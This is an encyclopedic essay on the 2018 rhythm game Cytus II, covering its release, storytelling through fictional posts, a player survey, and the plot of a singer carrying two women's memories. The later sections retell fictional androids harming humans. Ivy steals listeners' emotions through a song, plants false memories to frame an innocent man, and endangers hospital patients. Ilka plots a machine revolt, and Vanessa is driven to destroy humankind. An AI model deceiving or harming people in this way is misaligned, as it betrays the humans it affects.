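# Cytus II (2018): Transplanted Memory, Machine Minds and the DJ Æsir

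## The game, its world and how it tells its story

*Cytus II* is a rhythm game by the Taiwanese studio Rayark, in which the player taps the screen in time with music. It came out for phones and tablets in January 2018. Between songs, the player reads a long science-fiction story through posts on a fictional social network and recordings from the characters' private lives. The plot starts as a mystery about a concert but by the end concerns a singer who has two people's memories, an android trying to wake a companion from centuries of sleep, and the player, whose mind turns out to be inside the network.

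Æsir, the star DJ at the centre of the mystery, is an online identity of an android named Ivy, while the idol singer PAFF is human. The story involves little mind uploading (copying a person's mind from a brain into a computer). Most of the plot concerns memories that pass from one body to another.

### Release and play

Rayark, which began in Taipei in 2011, made its name with the first *Cytus* in 2012 and followed it with two more rhythm games, *Deemo* and *VOEZ*. *Cytus II* reached iOS on 18 January 2018, according to Pocket Gamer's *Cytus II is a rhythm-based game from the creators of VOEZ*. The Android version probably came out on 8 March 2018. An update that day to Android Authority's *You can pre-register for Rayark's rhythm game Cytus II* (2018) reported that the game was on sale in the Play Store, and TouchArcade (2018) had given the same date in advance. MiniReview's *Cytus II*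 lists 7 March, possibly because of a time zone difference. Gematsu gives 18 January for both systems, which is seven weeks too early for Android.

During a song, a horizontal line sweeps up and down the screen, changing speed with the music, and notes appear in its path. The player taps, holds, drags or flicks each note as the line crosses it. Every song has several difficulty levels, each with its own arrangement of notes, called a chart.

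### The characters

Every song belongs to a character, and each character has a playlist and a point of view on the plot. Rayark launched the game with five characters. Chad (2017) published the studio's descriptions of them in *Cytus II Launches Concept Website Along with Character Backstories*, and Reimaru Files' *Cytus II is Now Available on the iOS* (2018) matched each to a style of music.

PAFF is a 24-year-old singer who can fill virtual concerts for a week without a break, and her agency watches every statement she makes. Her songs are mostly electronic pop. NEKO#ΦωΦ, or NEKO, streams herself playing video games and gossips with her viewers, and her songs are more upbeat electronic music. ROBO_Head is a robot who judges everything by data and hosts an occasional radio show. His songs include dubstep and rave. Xenon leads a band and works in system security at A.R.C., the technology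 organisation that runs the network. He wants to rid the world of crime by his own methods, and his songs are metal. ConneR is a courtly middle-aged archaeologist who collects and plays ancient instruments and exploits legal loopholes to pay for his research. His songs mix classical and electronic music.

Cherry, the singer of Crystal Punk, joined the game in March 2018. Nora, a twelve-year-old scientist who built ROBO_Head, came later. She leads an organisation called Kyuu Hou Kai in a city of rival gangs.

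The base game cost $1.99 and included PAFF, NEKO and ROBO_Head. Xenon and ConneR cost $9.99 each. Each new character adds clues to the mystery, so a player who bought only the base game got clues from three of these five characters.

### From songs to posts to story

TouchArcade's *'Cytus II' Review* gives the clearest account of how playing songs unlocks the story. Finishing a song earns experience points only for the character whose song it is. Enough points raise that character's level, which opens more songs, harder charts for old songs, and more of the story. Each level adds one post to the in-game message board, according to *移動端音樂遊戲的創新角度與玩家體驗* (洪, 2025), a City University of Hong Kong study of the game. Characters eventually reach a level cap, and to get past it the player has to visit the message board and play other characters' songs, so nobody can follow PAFF alone from beginning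 to end. A song earns points each time the player finishes it, even with a low score, so a weak player can read the whole story by repeating easy charts.

The message board is iM, the social network of the game's world, which Rayark's store page promotes as a "story system". Musicians post there, fans reply, rumours spread, and the player can "like" posts. The rest of the story is in the OS logs, private recordings of what a character saw and did, which also unlock as the player works through that character's songs. The logs often contain what a character left out of their public posts on iM, and the player has to put the two together.

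When the player picks NEKO and finishes one of her songs, she gains a level and a new track opens. The track appears first on iM, where, according to a Kotaku reviewer, fictional fans argue over its merits before the player has heard it. Reading can also unlock songs. In the version 1.2 update of April 2018, the player unlocked songs from Rayark's role-playing game *Sdorica* by reading posts in NEKO's part of iM, according to the update notes in TouchArcade's *Rayark Adds 'Sdorica – Sunset' Songs* (2018). Once NEKO reaches her level cap, the player has to switch to PAFF or ROBO_Head and see what they have been doing.

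The game presents its central mystery in the same form. In the summary that Apple published alongside a developer interview, *You have (never) been to this concert*, someone posts traces of a huge concert that has vanished from all records and from everyone's memory. Other users call it a hoax. Then a few people write that they remember it, and some that they were there. The concert is Æsir-FEST, and in the first hours of the game the player knows about it only from a thread of strangers who contradict one another. This suits a story about unreliable memory, because the player has no more access to the facts than the people posting.

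The gameplay itself adds small pieces of characterisation. After each song, the character comments on the result. The *Ivy* page on the fan-run Cytus Wiki lists Ivy's comments, including "Not perfect, but still an outstanding emotion sample". This is an odd remark from a musician until the player learns what she has been collecting. Ming-yang Yu, the game's executive producer, told Apple that the designers also hide information in a chart's notes or make the notes react to the lyrics.

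Yu admitted in the same interview that he still had trouble explaining the plot. Rayark's studios in Taiwan and Japan developed the narrative together, but the Taiwanese team learned late in development that their Japanese colleagues had not followed it. "Even our Japanese team had a hard time wrapping their heads around it," Yu said, and the teams needed a week of meetings to agree on it. Apple's article compares the game with Rayark's earlier attempts at storytelling: a vague story hidden inside *Cytus*, a more cinematic one in *Deemo*, and diary entries in *VOEZ*. Players have more to piece together in *Cytus II* than in *VOEZ*, because the story comes from many authors instead of one group of friends, and some of those authors are mistaken or lying. Fan summaries of the plot differ, which is unsurprising given the developers' own difficulty with it.

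### A story in instalments

Rayark released only part of the plot in 2018. Over more than two years, it raised the level caps and added characters, and the story grew with each update.

| Version | Date | Addition to the story |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 18 January 2018 (iOS) | PAFF, NEKO, ROBO_Head, Xenon, ConneR |
| 1.1 | 8 March 2018 (Android), 15 March planned for iOS | Cherry; higher level caps, with new posts and songs |
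| 1.8 | between May 2018 and November 2019 | Nora; the story reaches Node 03 |
| 2.0 | after 1.8, by November 2019 | Ivy |
| 3.0 | end of March 2020 | Vanessa and the final chapter |
| 3.1 | May 2020 | Extra scenes from before the ending |
| 3.2 | 30 June 2020 | More of Ivy's storyline |
| 4.0 | July 2021 | Ilka, another android; a timeline for the whole plot |

The dates for Nora and Ivy are estimates, because their wiki pages list them only by version number. Version 1.2 was out at the end of April 2018, and *Storyline of Cytus 2* (2019), a fan's plot summary from November of that year, already retells Ivy's past, so both characters must have arrived between those dates.

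The update that introduced Nora widened the plot without starting a new story. The player reads archived records belonging to ROBO_Head, a character available since launch, which lead to Node 03, on the far side of the world, and to the girl who built him. Ivy was the first free character Rayark added after release. Her chapter goes back to the moment she wakes, before the events the player has been reading about. Vanessa leads the final chapter, and her music borrows from the other characters' styles. Apple's *Prepare for the grand finale* attributed this to her place at the core of the network that links them all.

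The main story ended with version 3.0 at the end of March 2020, according to Reimaru Files' *Cytus II Version 3.1 Adds New Songs* (2020). In announcing version 3.1, the developers promised to keep filling in the plot. Version 3.2 filled in more of Ivy's story, according to Reimaru Files' *Cytus II Version 3.2 Update Features the DJMAX Collab Song* (2020). By 2021 new players had three and a half years of posts and logs to read, and version 4.0 added a system that sorts them by version and date. Rayark marked that update by making the game free for a limited time, according to Philstar's *Rayark Inc. releases 'Cytus II' version 4.0 update* (2021).

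Those who played the game as it came out had to wait for each new part of the story, which later players do not. In a review on Rayark's App Store page for the game, a player who had started around versions 1.6 and 1.7 recalled plot twists that kept everyone guessing for weeks. In May 2026 the publisher Flyhigh Works and the developer Esquadra announced versions for Nintendo's Switch and Switch 2, due in 2027, with new songs and characters. Gematsu, reporting the announcement, put the mobile game's downloads at more than 18 million.

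### The world of the Nodes

Long before the story begins, a disease called the Ender Virus killed most of humanity. According to *Storyline of Cytus 2*, the survivors lay frozen while OPCI-series machines looked after them and prepared the world for their return. The more intelligent of these machines, the Architects, then helped people rebuild. Ivy and Vanessa are Architects. At some point the Architects were shut down en masse in an event called the Purge, and human society carried on without them.

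The rebuilt society counts years from its founding and labels them N.A., for New Age. Ivy wakes on the eve of N.A. 700. The supplementary scenes in version 3.1 take place late in N.A. 702, when drones in one city have begun to go out of control and nobody knows why. According to Cytus Wiki, Ivy slept for 500 years, which would put the Purge at about N.A. 200. By that dating, humans and Architects shared the new world for roughly two centuries, and humans forgot the Architects over the next five.

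They live in numbered cities called Nodes, and most of the story takes place in two of them. Node 08 is home to PAFF, NEKO, A.R.C. and the big entertainment companies. Several gangs control Node 03. Outside the Nodes, the virus still makes the land dangerous, and Ivy wakes in a jungle in one of these forbidden areas.

The Nodes are joined by cyTus, a virtual internet that A.R.C. set up and runs. Rayark says it lets people easily sync the real world with the online one, while Apple describes it more narrowly as a giant virtual city at the centre of the network. According to 洪, it is hosted on a solar-powered mainframe above the city, and more than 70 per cent of humanity is living a second life inside cyTus at any given moment. OS space, a layer where minds can meet and interact directly, lies below the part that ordinary users see. A few people, including Nora, can perceive this layer without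 equipment, an ability known as the Eye of Horus. Nora has lost her ordinary sight because of it.

### What the first *Cytus* left behind

*Cytus II* is set in the world of Rayark's *Cytus* (2012) and takes some of its central ideas from that game. According to the store page for *Cytus*, robots are the only sentient beings left in the distant future. Technology can transfer human memories into them, so in a sense mankind has survived. But a robot has limited space, and new memories gradually overwrite old ones. To preserve part of what would be lost, the robots convert the emotions in the old memories into music and store it in a place called Cytus. By playing the songs they can feel what the humans felt, and they dream that each of them has a soul.

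On this premise, a robot's memories identify it with a human being, but the robot loses those memories by going on living. The archive keeps the feelings without the events that caused them. The premise also explains why this is a rhythm game, since every song the player performs is one of these stored emotions.

Vanessa, the robot protagonist of the first game, discovers that she holds the memories of a woman who paid to have them transferred to prolong her life, and that the transfer was incomplete. The recovered emotions make her unhappy, and she sets out to delete them from herself and the other robots. On the way she finds living humans, frozen since the virus, and tries to wake them so they can start again. The society of the Nodes grew from this new start.

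Rayark reused names from the first game but changed their meanings. Cytus, an archive of feelings, became cyTus, a network full of living people. The sequel kept the link between music and emotion, as in the title of Ivy's paid song packs, *Emotion Samples*. It also brought back memory transfer, but the memories now go into a living human body.

### What reviewers and players made of the story

Most reviewers liked how the game tells its story. Kotaku's reviewer called the message board "an inventive way to add story to a rhythm game", but observed that the genre hardly needs a story. TouchArcade's reviewer expected some players to skip the messages, but gave the game four and a half stars out of five. In Android Central's *Cytus II might just be a perfect mobile rhythm game*, Rachel Mogan wrote that the social media posts and unlockable files built a "disconcertingly believable picture of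 the future".

Luke Filipowicz, who usually prefers games with robust stories, found the story of *Cytus II* "very minimal and not particularly gripping" in iMore's *Game of the week*, though the polished artwork and play won him over. He and Mogan probably disagree partly because they wrote at different times. His column appears to date from the launch period, when the level caps were low and Nora, Ivy and Vanessa were not yet in the game. Mogan was writing more than three years after release, with the main story complete. Filipowicz's description is fair to what someone would find in a few evenings of play, when the first posts show fans chatting about songs. This way of telling the story has a real drawback, since players need many hours of tapping to reach the plot.

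洪 collected 150 responses to an online questionnaire, recruiting from Rayark's official groups and large rhythm-game groups on the Chinese messaging service QQ. The respondents were all *Cytus II* players who had tried other Rayark rhythm games. Of the 150, 121 were male, and more than three quarters were between 17 and 22 years old. They answered questions about their playing habits and their history with Rayark, then rated the music, charts, gameplay, visuals and plot of *Cytus II*, and the game overall, from 1 to 9.

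Of these players, 24.0 per cent gave the plot a 7, 23.3 per cent an 8 and 26.0 per cent the full 9, while only 14.7 per cent gave it 5 or less. In total, 73.3 per cent rated the story 7 or better, compared with 78.6 per cent for the visuals, 72.7 per cent for the music and 67.3 per cent for the changes to the gameplay. They rated the story about as highly as the music, which is a strong result in a genre that people play for its songs.

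The respondents were recruited in fan groups, so 洪's claim that the sample represents rhythm-game players at large does not hold. The questionnaire had one item rating the plot and none on how much of it respondents had read. 洪 credited the forum format with much of the story's appeal, but no item covered the format. The options for why people choose Rayark's games were visuals, gameplay, music and the roster of composers, plus a blank line, but did not include story.

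The study appeared in 2025, but 洪 consulted its cited web pages between 2018 and February 2020, and wrote that the plots of the two *Cytus* games had so far shown no connection. Version 3.0 came out at the end of March 2020, so the respondents had very likely not seen the story's ending when they scored it.

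## PAFF: one singer with two people's memories

PAFF spends most of the game believing that she is Aroma White, a singer who lost her childhood memories in a car crash. Her body belongs to another young musician, Kaori Minamiya, and her memories of being Aroma come from someone who is dead. Among the fan accounts, *Storyline of Cytus 2* gives the fullest chronology. TV Tropes, a fan-run encyclopedia of storytelling devices, and Cytus Wiki's *PAFF* differ from it on some important details.

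### The crash and the operation

Aroma is a nervous student with a remarkable voice. She comes second in a talent show whose winner gets a contract, but a small company, Monophonic Entertainment, offers her one anyway. Her older sister Helena, who once worked three jobs to support them both, lets her sign if Helena can be her agent.

Helena's husband, Noah Black, heads a research department at A.R.C. and encourages Aroma to keep practising. In *Storyline of Cytus 2*, he also comes home drunk and hits her, then asks her to forgive him, and she does. According to TV Tropes, the game heavily implies that he tried to sexually assault her when she was 16, but that he passed out before he could.

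All three are in a car accident on the way to a concert. Helena has taken the seat with the broken belt to keep her sister safe. Aroma's belt holds but traps her in the wreck, and debris lodges in her brain. A doctor gives her a month to live, and a risky operation to remove the debris does not save her.

At A.R.C., Noah is researching how to transfer memories from one person to another, which he sees as a route to immortality. He has almost finished when his superior, Leo, cancels the budget and the publication, telling him to wait until the world is ready for the technology. Leo then puts Noah in charge of an independent unit called Department 0, raises his salary and orders an AI system to watch him. When Noah proposes using the method on Aroma, Helena objects that it is too dangerous and that A.R.C. has stopped the work. He shouts that she loves her own sister less than he does, and she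 gives in.

The method needs a living body. Kaori lives in Node 03, where Grandma Feng, an old woman who runs a flower shop, has adopted her and a boy named Hayato. Kaori sings and plays keyboard, Hayato drums, and they hope to become musicians in Node 08. After a performance at a restaurant, human traffickers connected to the Baro Brotherhood, a Node 08 gang, kidnap Kaori when she goes to move her keyboard. They ship her in a sealed container, which accidentally opens in contaminated land and lets in the Ender Virus, but she survives it.

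Noah asks his former boss, Phoenix Wyle, for help. A.R.C. dismissed Phoenix, who now works for a gang in Node 03. Phoenix has a machine that can make one person look identical to another if their sex and blood type match. Kaori already resembles Aroma, and the machine removes the remaining differences. As Noah suppresses Kaori's memories, they appear on a screen, and nearly all of them show Hayato smiling. He then transplants Aroma's memories into her brain. Her body reacts violently to the first attempt, and Noah becomes hysterical when Helena tells him to give up. They try again three days later, and this time the patient's mind functions as Aroma's. Noah wants to run more tests, but Helena stops him.

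### How PAFF finds out

The young woman who recovers remembers little from before the crash, which her head injury could explain. But she can play the piano, which Aroma never could, and she sings songs Aroma never learned. Helena begins to feel that this is not really her sister.

At school, other students accuse PAFF of faking amnesia for publicity. When bullies threaten her friend Iris, one of PAFF's "stabilizing discs" comes off, and PAFF, usually timid, grabs a bully and coldly demands an apology. The discs' name suggests that the transplant needed constant support. Helena changes her sister's phone number and turns away Iris and another friend, Daniel, when they visit.

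Years later, after Æsir-FEST, PAFF starts to recall things that contradict what Helena and Noah have told her about her life. She faints on stage while singing "Gravity" at her seventh-anniversary concert. It is unclear how long she has lived as Aroma by then. TV Tropes places the crash on the day of her debut, which would make it about seven years, but also says that Kaori went missing only three years ago.

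In an argument at the hospital, Noah blames Helena for cutting the tests short and says he expects PAFF to lose all her memories of the present within a few years. According to Cytus Wiki, Noah himself caused the malfunction by leaving out the memory of his assault on Aroma when he tried to transfer all the others. The piano playing began long before Æsir-FEST, so the festival, which is the cause given on TV Tropes, cannot fully explain why Kaori's memories returned. They were never fully suppressed, and the festival probably brought back more of them.

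Monophonic monitors PAFF's account on iM, so she opens another under a man's name, "Drew", and writes there about her growing doubts over who she is. When Helena presses her to perform again, she screams that she no longer wants to. Soon afterwards she runs away and spends two weeks on the streets.

NEKO finds PAFF in the rain and takes her for a beggar. NEKO has been insulting PAFF online for years because Monophonic left NEKO's name off a song the two made together. PAFF knew nothing about the missing credit. NEKO hides PAFF in her bedroom and helps her disguise herself, and the two go looking for Aroma's old classmates. That search could only have told PAFF about Aroma. The connection to Kaori comes from Hayato, who became a reporter in Node 08 to search for her. He notices that PAFF rubs her temples when she is nervous, a trick Kaori once taught him.

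When men from Monophonic arrive at NEKO's house, PAFF escapes in the family car and discovers that Noah is driving. He tells her about the operation and takes her home, where he plans to repeat it and this time erase her memories completely. Helena has accepted that Aroma died because of the crash. While Noah is out, Helena drives PAFF to a bar owned by Joe, a former bandmate of Xenon's. In the basement, PAFF recovers more memories of both lives. She then takes a train to Node 03 with NEKO and Hayato to learn about Kaori's past, and they end up at Nora's organisation, Kyuu Hou Kai.

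### The Eye of Horus

While in hiding, PAFF dreams about Daniel and another classmate, Clara, and wakes with a nosebleed. She thinks she is remembering them, but she has been seeing recent surveillance camera footage, which is neither Aroma's memory nor Kaori's.

Nora recognises the ability as the Eye of Horus, which she also has. Both survived exposure to the Ender Virus. Nora was exposed as a baby, when researchers discarded her outside the Node after a failed experiment. She believes that their bodies have adapted to live with the virus rather than become strictly immune, and characters in the game suspect that this coexistence produces the ability. Exposure alone cannot be enough, since the virus killed most of humanity. The game gives no worked-out mechanism for how an infection would let a brain receive data from a network.

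The ability damages those who use it. A gang in Node 03 used to sell customers time with Nora, who searched the network for thieves or missing people until she collapsed. According to TV Tropes, continued use has made her blind. According to Cytus Wiki, she is not blind, but her optic nerves are "locked deep inside the OS space", and she sees what is in front of her through live footage from Unit-01, the device she also uses to speak.

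By the time PAFF arrives, Nora can no longer look into OS space, so she asks PAFF to search A.R.C.'s closed database, the Library. There PAFF senses a hatred of all humans and collapses. Nora finds that the virus is more active in PAFF's body than in her own and thinks PAFF may become stronger than she is. Nora teaches PAFF to use the ability without lasting harm to herself, and PAFF eventually learns to take control of machines, a skill she needs in the final battle. The power comes from what happened to Kaori's body on the way to Node 08, and Aroma never had it.

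### Aroma, Kaori or both?

Noah's procedure moves memories from one human brain to another, whereas in the first *Cytus* they are moved into a machine. Aroma is dead, so she can't dispute PAFF's claim to her name. But Kaori's brain is still alive, and Noah has erased only some of its memories.

Philosophers have worked on cases close to this one, though the game itself does not argue for a theory of personal identity. In the chapter on identity that he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, John Locke held that a person extends back as far as their consciousness does. He wrote that if a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought the prince's memories with it, the result would be the same person as the prince. By this test, the patient who recovers after the second attempt is Aroma, because she remembers the talent show and has no idea that she ever lived in Node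 03.

The objection that she only seems to remember the talent show, because her brain was never there, assumes that the person on that stage was someone else, which is the point in dispute. Locke's view faces a more serious problem when Kaori's memories return. PAFF's consciousness now reaches back to two childhoods, so she should be the same person as both Aroma and Kaori. But Aroma and Kaori were two people living at the same time on opposite sides of the world, and one person cannot be identical to both. Derek Parfit, who discussed people fusing together in "Personal Identity" (1971), argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees. On his view, PAFF could partly continue both lives without being identical to either woman.

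If having the same body, or just the same brain, makes someone the same person, PAFF has been Kaori all along, with an altered face and false beliefs about her past. Bernard Williams tested this kind of view in "The Self and the Future" (1970) by describing one procedure in two ways. In the first description, a machine exchanges the memories and characters of two people, A and B. Beforehand, each must choose, selfishly, which body will later receive money and which will be tortured. It seems sensible for A to want the money to go to B's body, since the person in that body will remember being A. This makes the procedure look like an exchange of bodies.

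In the second description, someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow. They then add, one step at a time, that before that you will lose your memory, that your character will change, that you will have false memories, that these will match a real person's life, and that they will come from that person's brain. Williams could not find a step at which it became reasonable to stop being afraid. He tentatively concluded that A should protect A's own body.

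Kaori's operation is close to the last of these steps. If Noah had described it to her the night before, along with the violent reaction, the bullying and the years of overwork to come, she would have taken little comfort in hearing that she would think she was Aroma while all this happened. She would have had even more reason for fear than Williams's victim, because her memories would one day return. The body view therefore explains well what was done to Kaori, but explains less well why Aroma's attachments still mean so much to PAFF once she knows the truth.

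PAFF decides who she is only gradually. After Noah tells her about the operation, she decides that Helena is still her sister. On the train to Node 03, she is starting to act more like Kaori, and NEKO and Hayato are unsure what to call her. She tells them to use whichever name they like. Later she asks Nora to stop calling her Kaori, because she does not want to ignore her memories from Aroma. By the end she considers herself both Kaori and Aroma. NEKO still calls her "Aroma-chan", after the girl NEKO came to know.

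Cytus Wiki also describes PAFF as both women. TV Tropes records her answer but also lists her under "Clone by Conversion" and calls her "basically a clone of the original Aroma White". That describes what Noah was trying to make better than it describes PAFF, who has Kaori's skills, eventually Kaori's memories, and several years of life that belonged to neither girl. Her claim to be both convincingly describes what is in her mind and whom she cares about. It doesn't establish that Aroma survived, because someone can inherit another person's memories, and even her family, without being that person.

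### What Noah and Helena owed Kaori

Kaori never consented to what was done to her. Traffickers kidnapped her, and Noah then suppressed the memories that would have let her object afterwards. Aroma did not choose the transplant either. She was in a coma, able at most to move a finger, and her sister and brother-in-law decided for her.

Phoenix tells Noah that he is stealing an innocent girl's life, but helps him anyway because he thinks saving Aroma is the only way Noah can make up for what he did to her. This defence depends on Aroma surviving the transplant, and Noah wronged Kaori whether or not she did. If memory makes the person, he saved Aroma by taking the life of Kaori, who was healthy. If the body makes the person, he didn't save Aroma at all, and he forced Kaori to live with a false past.

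After the operation, Noah and Helena owed PAFF the truth, and every year of silence added to the harm. They also owed it to the people looking for her. When Grandma Feng was old, blind and dying, Hayato used perfume and recordings of Kaori's voice to convince her that he had brought Kaori home. Helena had agreed to the transplant so that her sister could have a second life, then kept her from the friends who might have made that life worth living. Helena finally wants to confess, but PAFF runs away before she can. When Helena refuses to let Noah operate again, she is for the first time putting PAFF ahead of the sister she lost.

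Noah's second plan is harder to excuse than his first, because Aroma is no longer dying and he already regrets what he did to Kaori. It would also destroy the memories PAFF has made since the first operation. PAFF still forgives him, and he later apologises to both Aroma and Kaori. According to TV Tropes, many players lost all sympathy for him over the assault and doubted his wish to repent. PAFF can forgive him for what he did to her and to Kaori, whose body and memories she has. Her right to forgive the assault is less certain, because the victim was Aroma, who may not have survived.

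## Æsir, Ivy and Vanessa: the machines behind the star

To most people in the Nodes, Æsir is a DJ whose face and past are unknown. According to Rayark's Chinese store page, his music drives listeners wild, and he suddenly announced a festival with an idol singer and a popular DJ as opening acts. In the hour before admission, views reached the tens of millions and broke every record. He became a legend in only two years, and his avatar, according to TV Tropes, is a masculine, mechanical figure with pink horns and two narrow red eyes in its visor.

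Version 2.0 reveals that Æsir is Ivy, a white-haired android in a baggy hoodie. His figure fades into hers in the opening animation. "This shall be my new identity," she says in the same update, according to TV Tropes.

### What Ivy wants

When Ivy wakes in the jungle, she wants to return to Shelter 8 to find Vanessa, another Architect. In *Storyline of Cytus 2* she goes the opposite way, because a party of humans has an animal she had rescued from a trap. They shoot at her when she tries to free it, and she ends up riding into Node 08 on their vehicle. The machines there reject her commands because she lacks authorisation. A public information terminal gives a history she knows to be wrong, in which humans always had advanced technology and the OPCI machines disappeared once their "duty" was done. But it also usefully records that A.R.C. excavated a "Library" in N.A. 693 and began using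 the technology inside.

Ivy breaks into A.R.C.'s headquarters during a tour and finds Vanessa comatose in the Library. A.R.C. had moved her body there from the excavation site and built cyTus on her system. Humans have now made Vanessa a central system, although she has always needed one herself to stay stable.

Ivy decides to build a substitute that can support Vanessa, which requires human memories and the emotions in them. She writes an algorithm that converts emotion into music and back again. She first uses it on her own past feelings and releases the results as Æsir's songs.

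Her after-song comments, listed on Cytus Wiki, fit this plan, and the player is apparently one of her sources. After a good result she notes that the "conversion rate" is high. After a poor one she complains, "This memory data is too broken to use," and considers more extreme methods. Another comment begins "If she can hear a voice like this..." and breaks off.

Æsir's second purpose, according to Cytus Wiki, is to find out what humans are hiding behind the core of cyTus. But in *Storyline of Cytus 2*, Ivy already knows that the core is Vanessa when she invents Æsir, so she can't have needed the disguise to discover that. She may still have wanted to know how humans had advanced so far, which Cytus Wiki also lists among her concerns.

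### Æsir-FEST and the attacks that followed

Ivy invites PAFF, ROBO_Head and Cherry to perform at Æsir-FEST, where Xenon is backstage. People connect to cyTus through a chip behind the ear. Æsir's song "CHAOS" is really a program that enters listeners' minds and extracts their emotional data. Ivy then erases the listeners' memories of the event, so the threads on iM contradict one another.

NEKO wasn't at the festival. This is easy to miss, because ConneR later presses her to tell him what happened there, and the unnamed "popular DJ" on the store page could be mistaken for her. In *Storyline of Cytus 2*, she tells her friend Linda on a call that she turned down an invitation because PAFF was performing. TV Tropes also lists her as absent, because she dislikes Monophonic. Both sources are fans' accounts of the game's logs, but her absence also fits what Ivy does next.

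The festival doesn't yield enough. Later, a fan takes a selfie with NEKO in the street and happens to catch Ivy in the background, which gives Ivy the idea of using NEKO's audience. She calls NEKO during a stream with nearly 80,000 viewers and attacks everyone watching. The player takes part in the attack. When NEKO reaches level 25, a call from Æsir interrupts the song menu, and the player has to get through a corrupted version of "CHAOS". Afterwards, NEKO's portrait replaces every other character's on the selection screen.

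The attack came through NEKO's phone, so the authorities arrest her. Xenon and Cherry help clear her name, but Ivy has also planted a false memory in which Xenon was the attacker. NEKO gets a violent headache when she sees him on the news, but still tries to believe he is innocent. Ivy notices her resistance, which TV Tropes lists among Ivy's reasons for thinking humans are special.

Xenon is the one person close to finding Ivy. He has sent an AI program to investigate the festival, and Cherry remembers some of the dates when Æsir contacted her. Together they trace the signal from place to place and destroy a proxy robot that Ivy set up. Ivy captures his program and remarks that such technology is completely obedient and has no thoughts of its own. She then plants a false address in it, so that anyone who tracks Æsir will find Xenon.

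At Xenon's trial, the prosecution argues that he collected memories to treat his sister Shannon, who has a trauma disorder caused by virtual reality, and then accidentally wiped his own memory. Xenon had in fact been looking for a cure for her, and he no longer trusts his memories, which Ivy has altered, so he pleads guilty. The real culprit is Æsir, whose motive was close to the one the prosecution describes, since she stole memories to help someone she loved. ConneR and Cherry later break Xenon out of prison.

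Ivy gathers enough data to wake Vanessa, though not permanently. As Vanessa begins to wake, cyTus fails for several days, and iM fails with it. TV Tropes attributes the failure to Vanessa's awakening, though users must have thought it was another of Æsir's attacks. A nurse in the game comments that many patients died because their life support needed the network. Ivy knew that cyTus ran on Vanessa and put everyone else at risk by waking her, though she didn't set out to kill the patients.

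Ivy is not indifferent to humans, however. While staying in a cemetery, she saves a girl who falls when a railing gives way, then wonders why she did it. The girl has dropped a doll she had promised to share with her dead sister. Ivy thinks about returning it but decides not to.

### The Architects and the Purge

Centuries earlier, the OPCI machines followed the Hyperion Protocol, the procedure for reviving human civilisation. Most did routine work, but two units, OPCI_2501_IV and OPCI_2501_V, were unusually emotional. According to Cytus Wiki, the first unit's emotions and free will emerged "from nothing". The two named themselves Ivy and Vanessa after the letters at the ends of their numbers, talked almost every day, and began to question the protocol's authority.

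Vanessa copes less well with her emotions. She has to keep returning to the central Cytus system to be reviewed and synchronised, or she would die. Cytus Wiki classes her as "half-awakened", while Ivy can break her programming altogether.

Another Architect, OPCI_2404_IL, or Ilka, shows the pair a projection of human violence. Vanessa is horrified, and Ivy orders Ilka to stop. Ilka believes that humans imposed the Hyperion Protocol on the machines to use them as slaves. She plans to halt the reconstruction by making the system destroy itself. Ivy would be among the machines that survive, which Ilka calls the Blessed, but Vanessa would probably die. Ilka thinks Vanessa's dependence on the mainframe shows that the protocol still controls her.

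Ilka has a serious point, since a machine that can't refuse its work hasn't agreed to do it. But her remedy would kill the machines with the least freedom. She also treats Vanessa's need for maintenance as proof that Vanessa has no will of her own, even though Vanessa has been questioning the protocol too. Ivy won't accept a plan that sacrifices her.

Sources differ on what happened next. In *Storyline of Cytus 2*, Ilka has miscalculated, and other units attack both her group and Ivy. Ivy hides Vanessa, tells her to connect to the system by cable so she can keep synchronising, and goes to meet Ilka. In the fighting that follows, Ivy is separated from the group and falls into her long sleep. Ilka's group reassembles and sets off for Node 08.

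In Cytus Wiki's version, Ivy repeatedly turns Ilka down but eventually agrees to help the Blessed if Ilka helps her build a temporary system for Vanessa. Ivy then betrays Ilka, which leads to the Purge. Apple reports only that the mainframe lost power and the two friends were separated. Ilka got her own chapter in 2021, well after the fan summary first appeared, so the wiki may include material that the summary's author had not seen. In both versions, Ivy was trying to keep Vanessa alive.

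The date is also uncertain. When Vanessa wakes, Ivy tells her she has been asleep for 553 years, which would mean she fell asleep around N.A. 150, about 50 years earlier than Cytus Wiki's round figure implies.

### Why Vanessa turns on humanity

Vanessa was once kind and friendly. The footage of human violence appalled her, but it didn't turn her against people at the time. When Ivy wakes her, the first thing she recalls is a need to destroy humankind. She also resents humans for experimenting on her. Ivy, who no longer wants to hurt anyone, tries to calm her but has to disconnect because Vanessa is so unstable.

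On one reading, Vanessa has judged humanity guilty. She has seen Ilka's projection, and A.R.C. has used her body as a power source. As the core of cyTus, she may also have been exposed to the worst of what people do online. These are real grievances, and she consented to none of it. But Ilka chose the footage in the projection to win recruits, and Vanessa has had little chance to see anything that would balance it.

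The other reading is that something has taken control of her. TV Tropes describes a protocol, of unknown origin, that compels Architects to kill humans and has returned in one generation of machines after another. Only fully awakened Architects are immune. The clearest evidence comes from Rin Yazawa, a shy A.R.C. researcher who is secretly an Architect called Unit 10. Hundreds of years ago, Unit 10 served and befriended a human girl named Rin, but the protocol then forced Unit 10 to kill her. Like Vanessa, Unit 10 was half-awakened, so she was conscious throughout but couldn't stop herself. She tore out the wires to her eyes so she wouldn't have to watch.

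Vanessa's behaviour fits this pattern. Her words slur when she talks about destroying humans, and her memories are disrupted. If the protocol works on her as it did on Unit 10, Ilka was partly right that something could override Vanessa's will, but blamed the wrong protocol.

Whatever controls Vanessa can also plan, which an ordinary malfunction wouldn't explain. After Cherry's death, Xenon meets an imitation of her in digital space that Vanessa created to lure him into a trap. Ivy suspects that Vanessa made it by absorbing what was left of Cherry's mind. TV Tropes, discussing a later update, leaves open whether the mind responsible is Vanessa's or that of some "malevolent force" guiding her.

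The second reading explains the killing better, because Unit 10 killed someone she loved and had no grievance against. But Vanessa still has good reason to be angry at A.R.C., and the protocol probably turns that anger into a campaign against everyone. Players who met her in version 2.0 had less reason to read her this way, because the story revealed the protocol only in later updates.

The characters are slow to connect Vanessa with the drones. When drones attack a medical centre in Node 03, Xenon notices that they are flying in formation, so someone must be controlling them. Two gang leaders, Ryu and Diego, had just agreed to attack the centre to weaken Nora's organisation, Kyuu Hou Kai. After bombings around Joe's bar in Node 08, the group suspects Diego again, though they are puzzled that he would attack his own territory. PAFF looks through the network for Joe and feels the same hatred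 she felt in the Library, which suggests that Vanessa was already involved.

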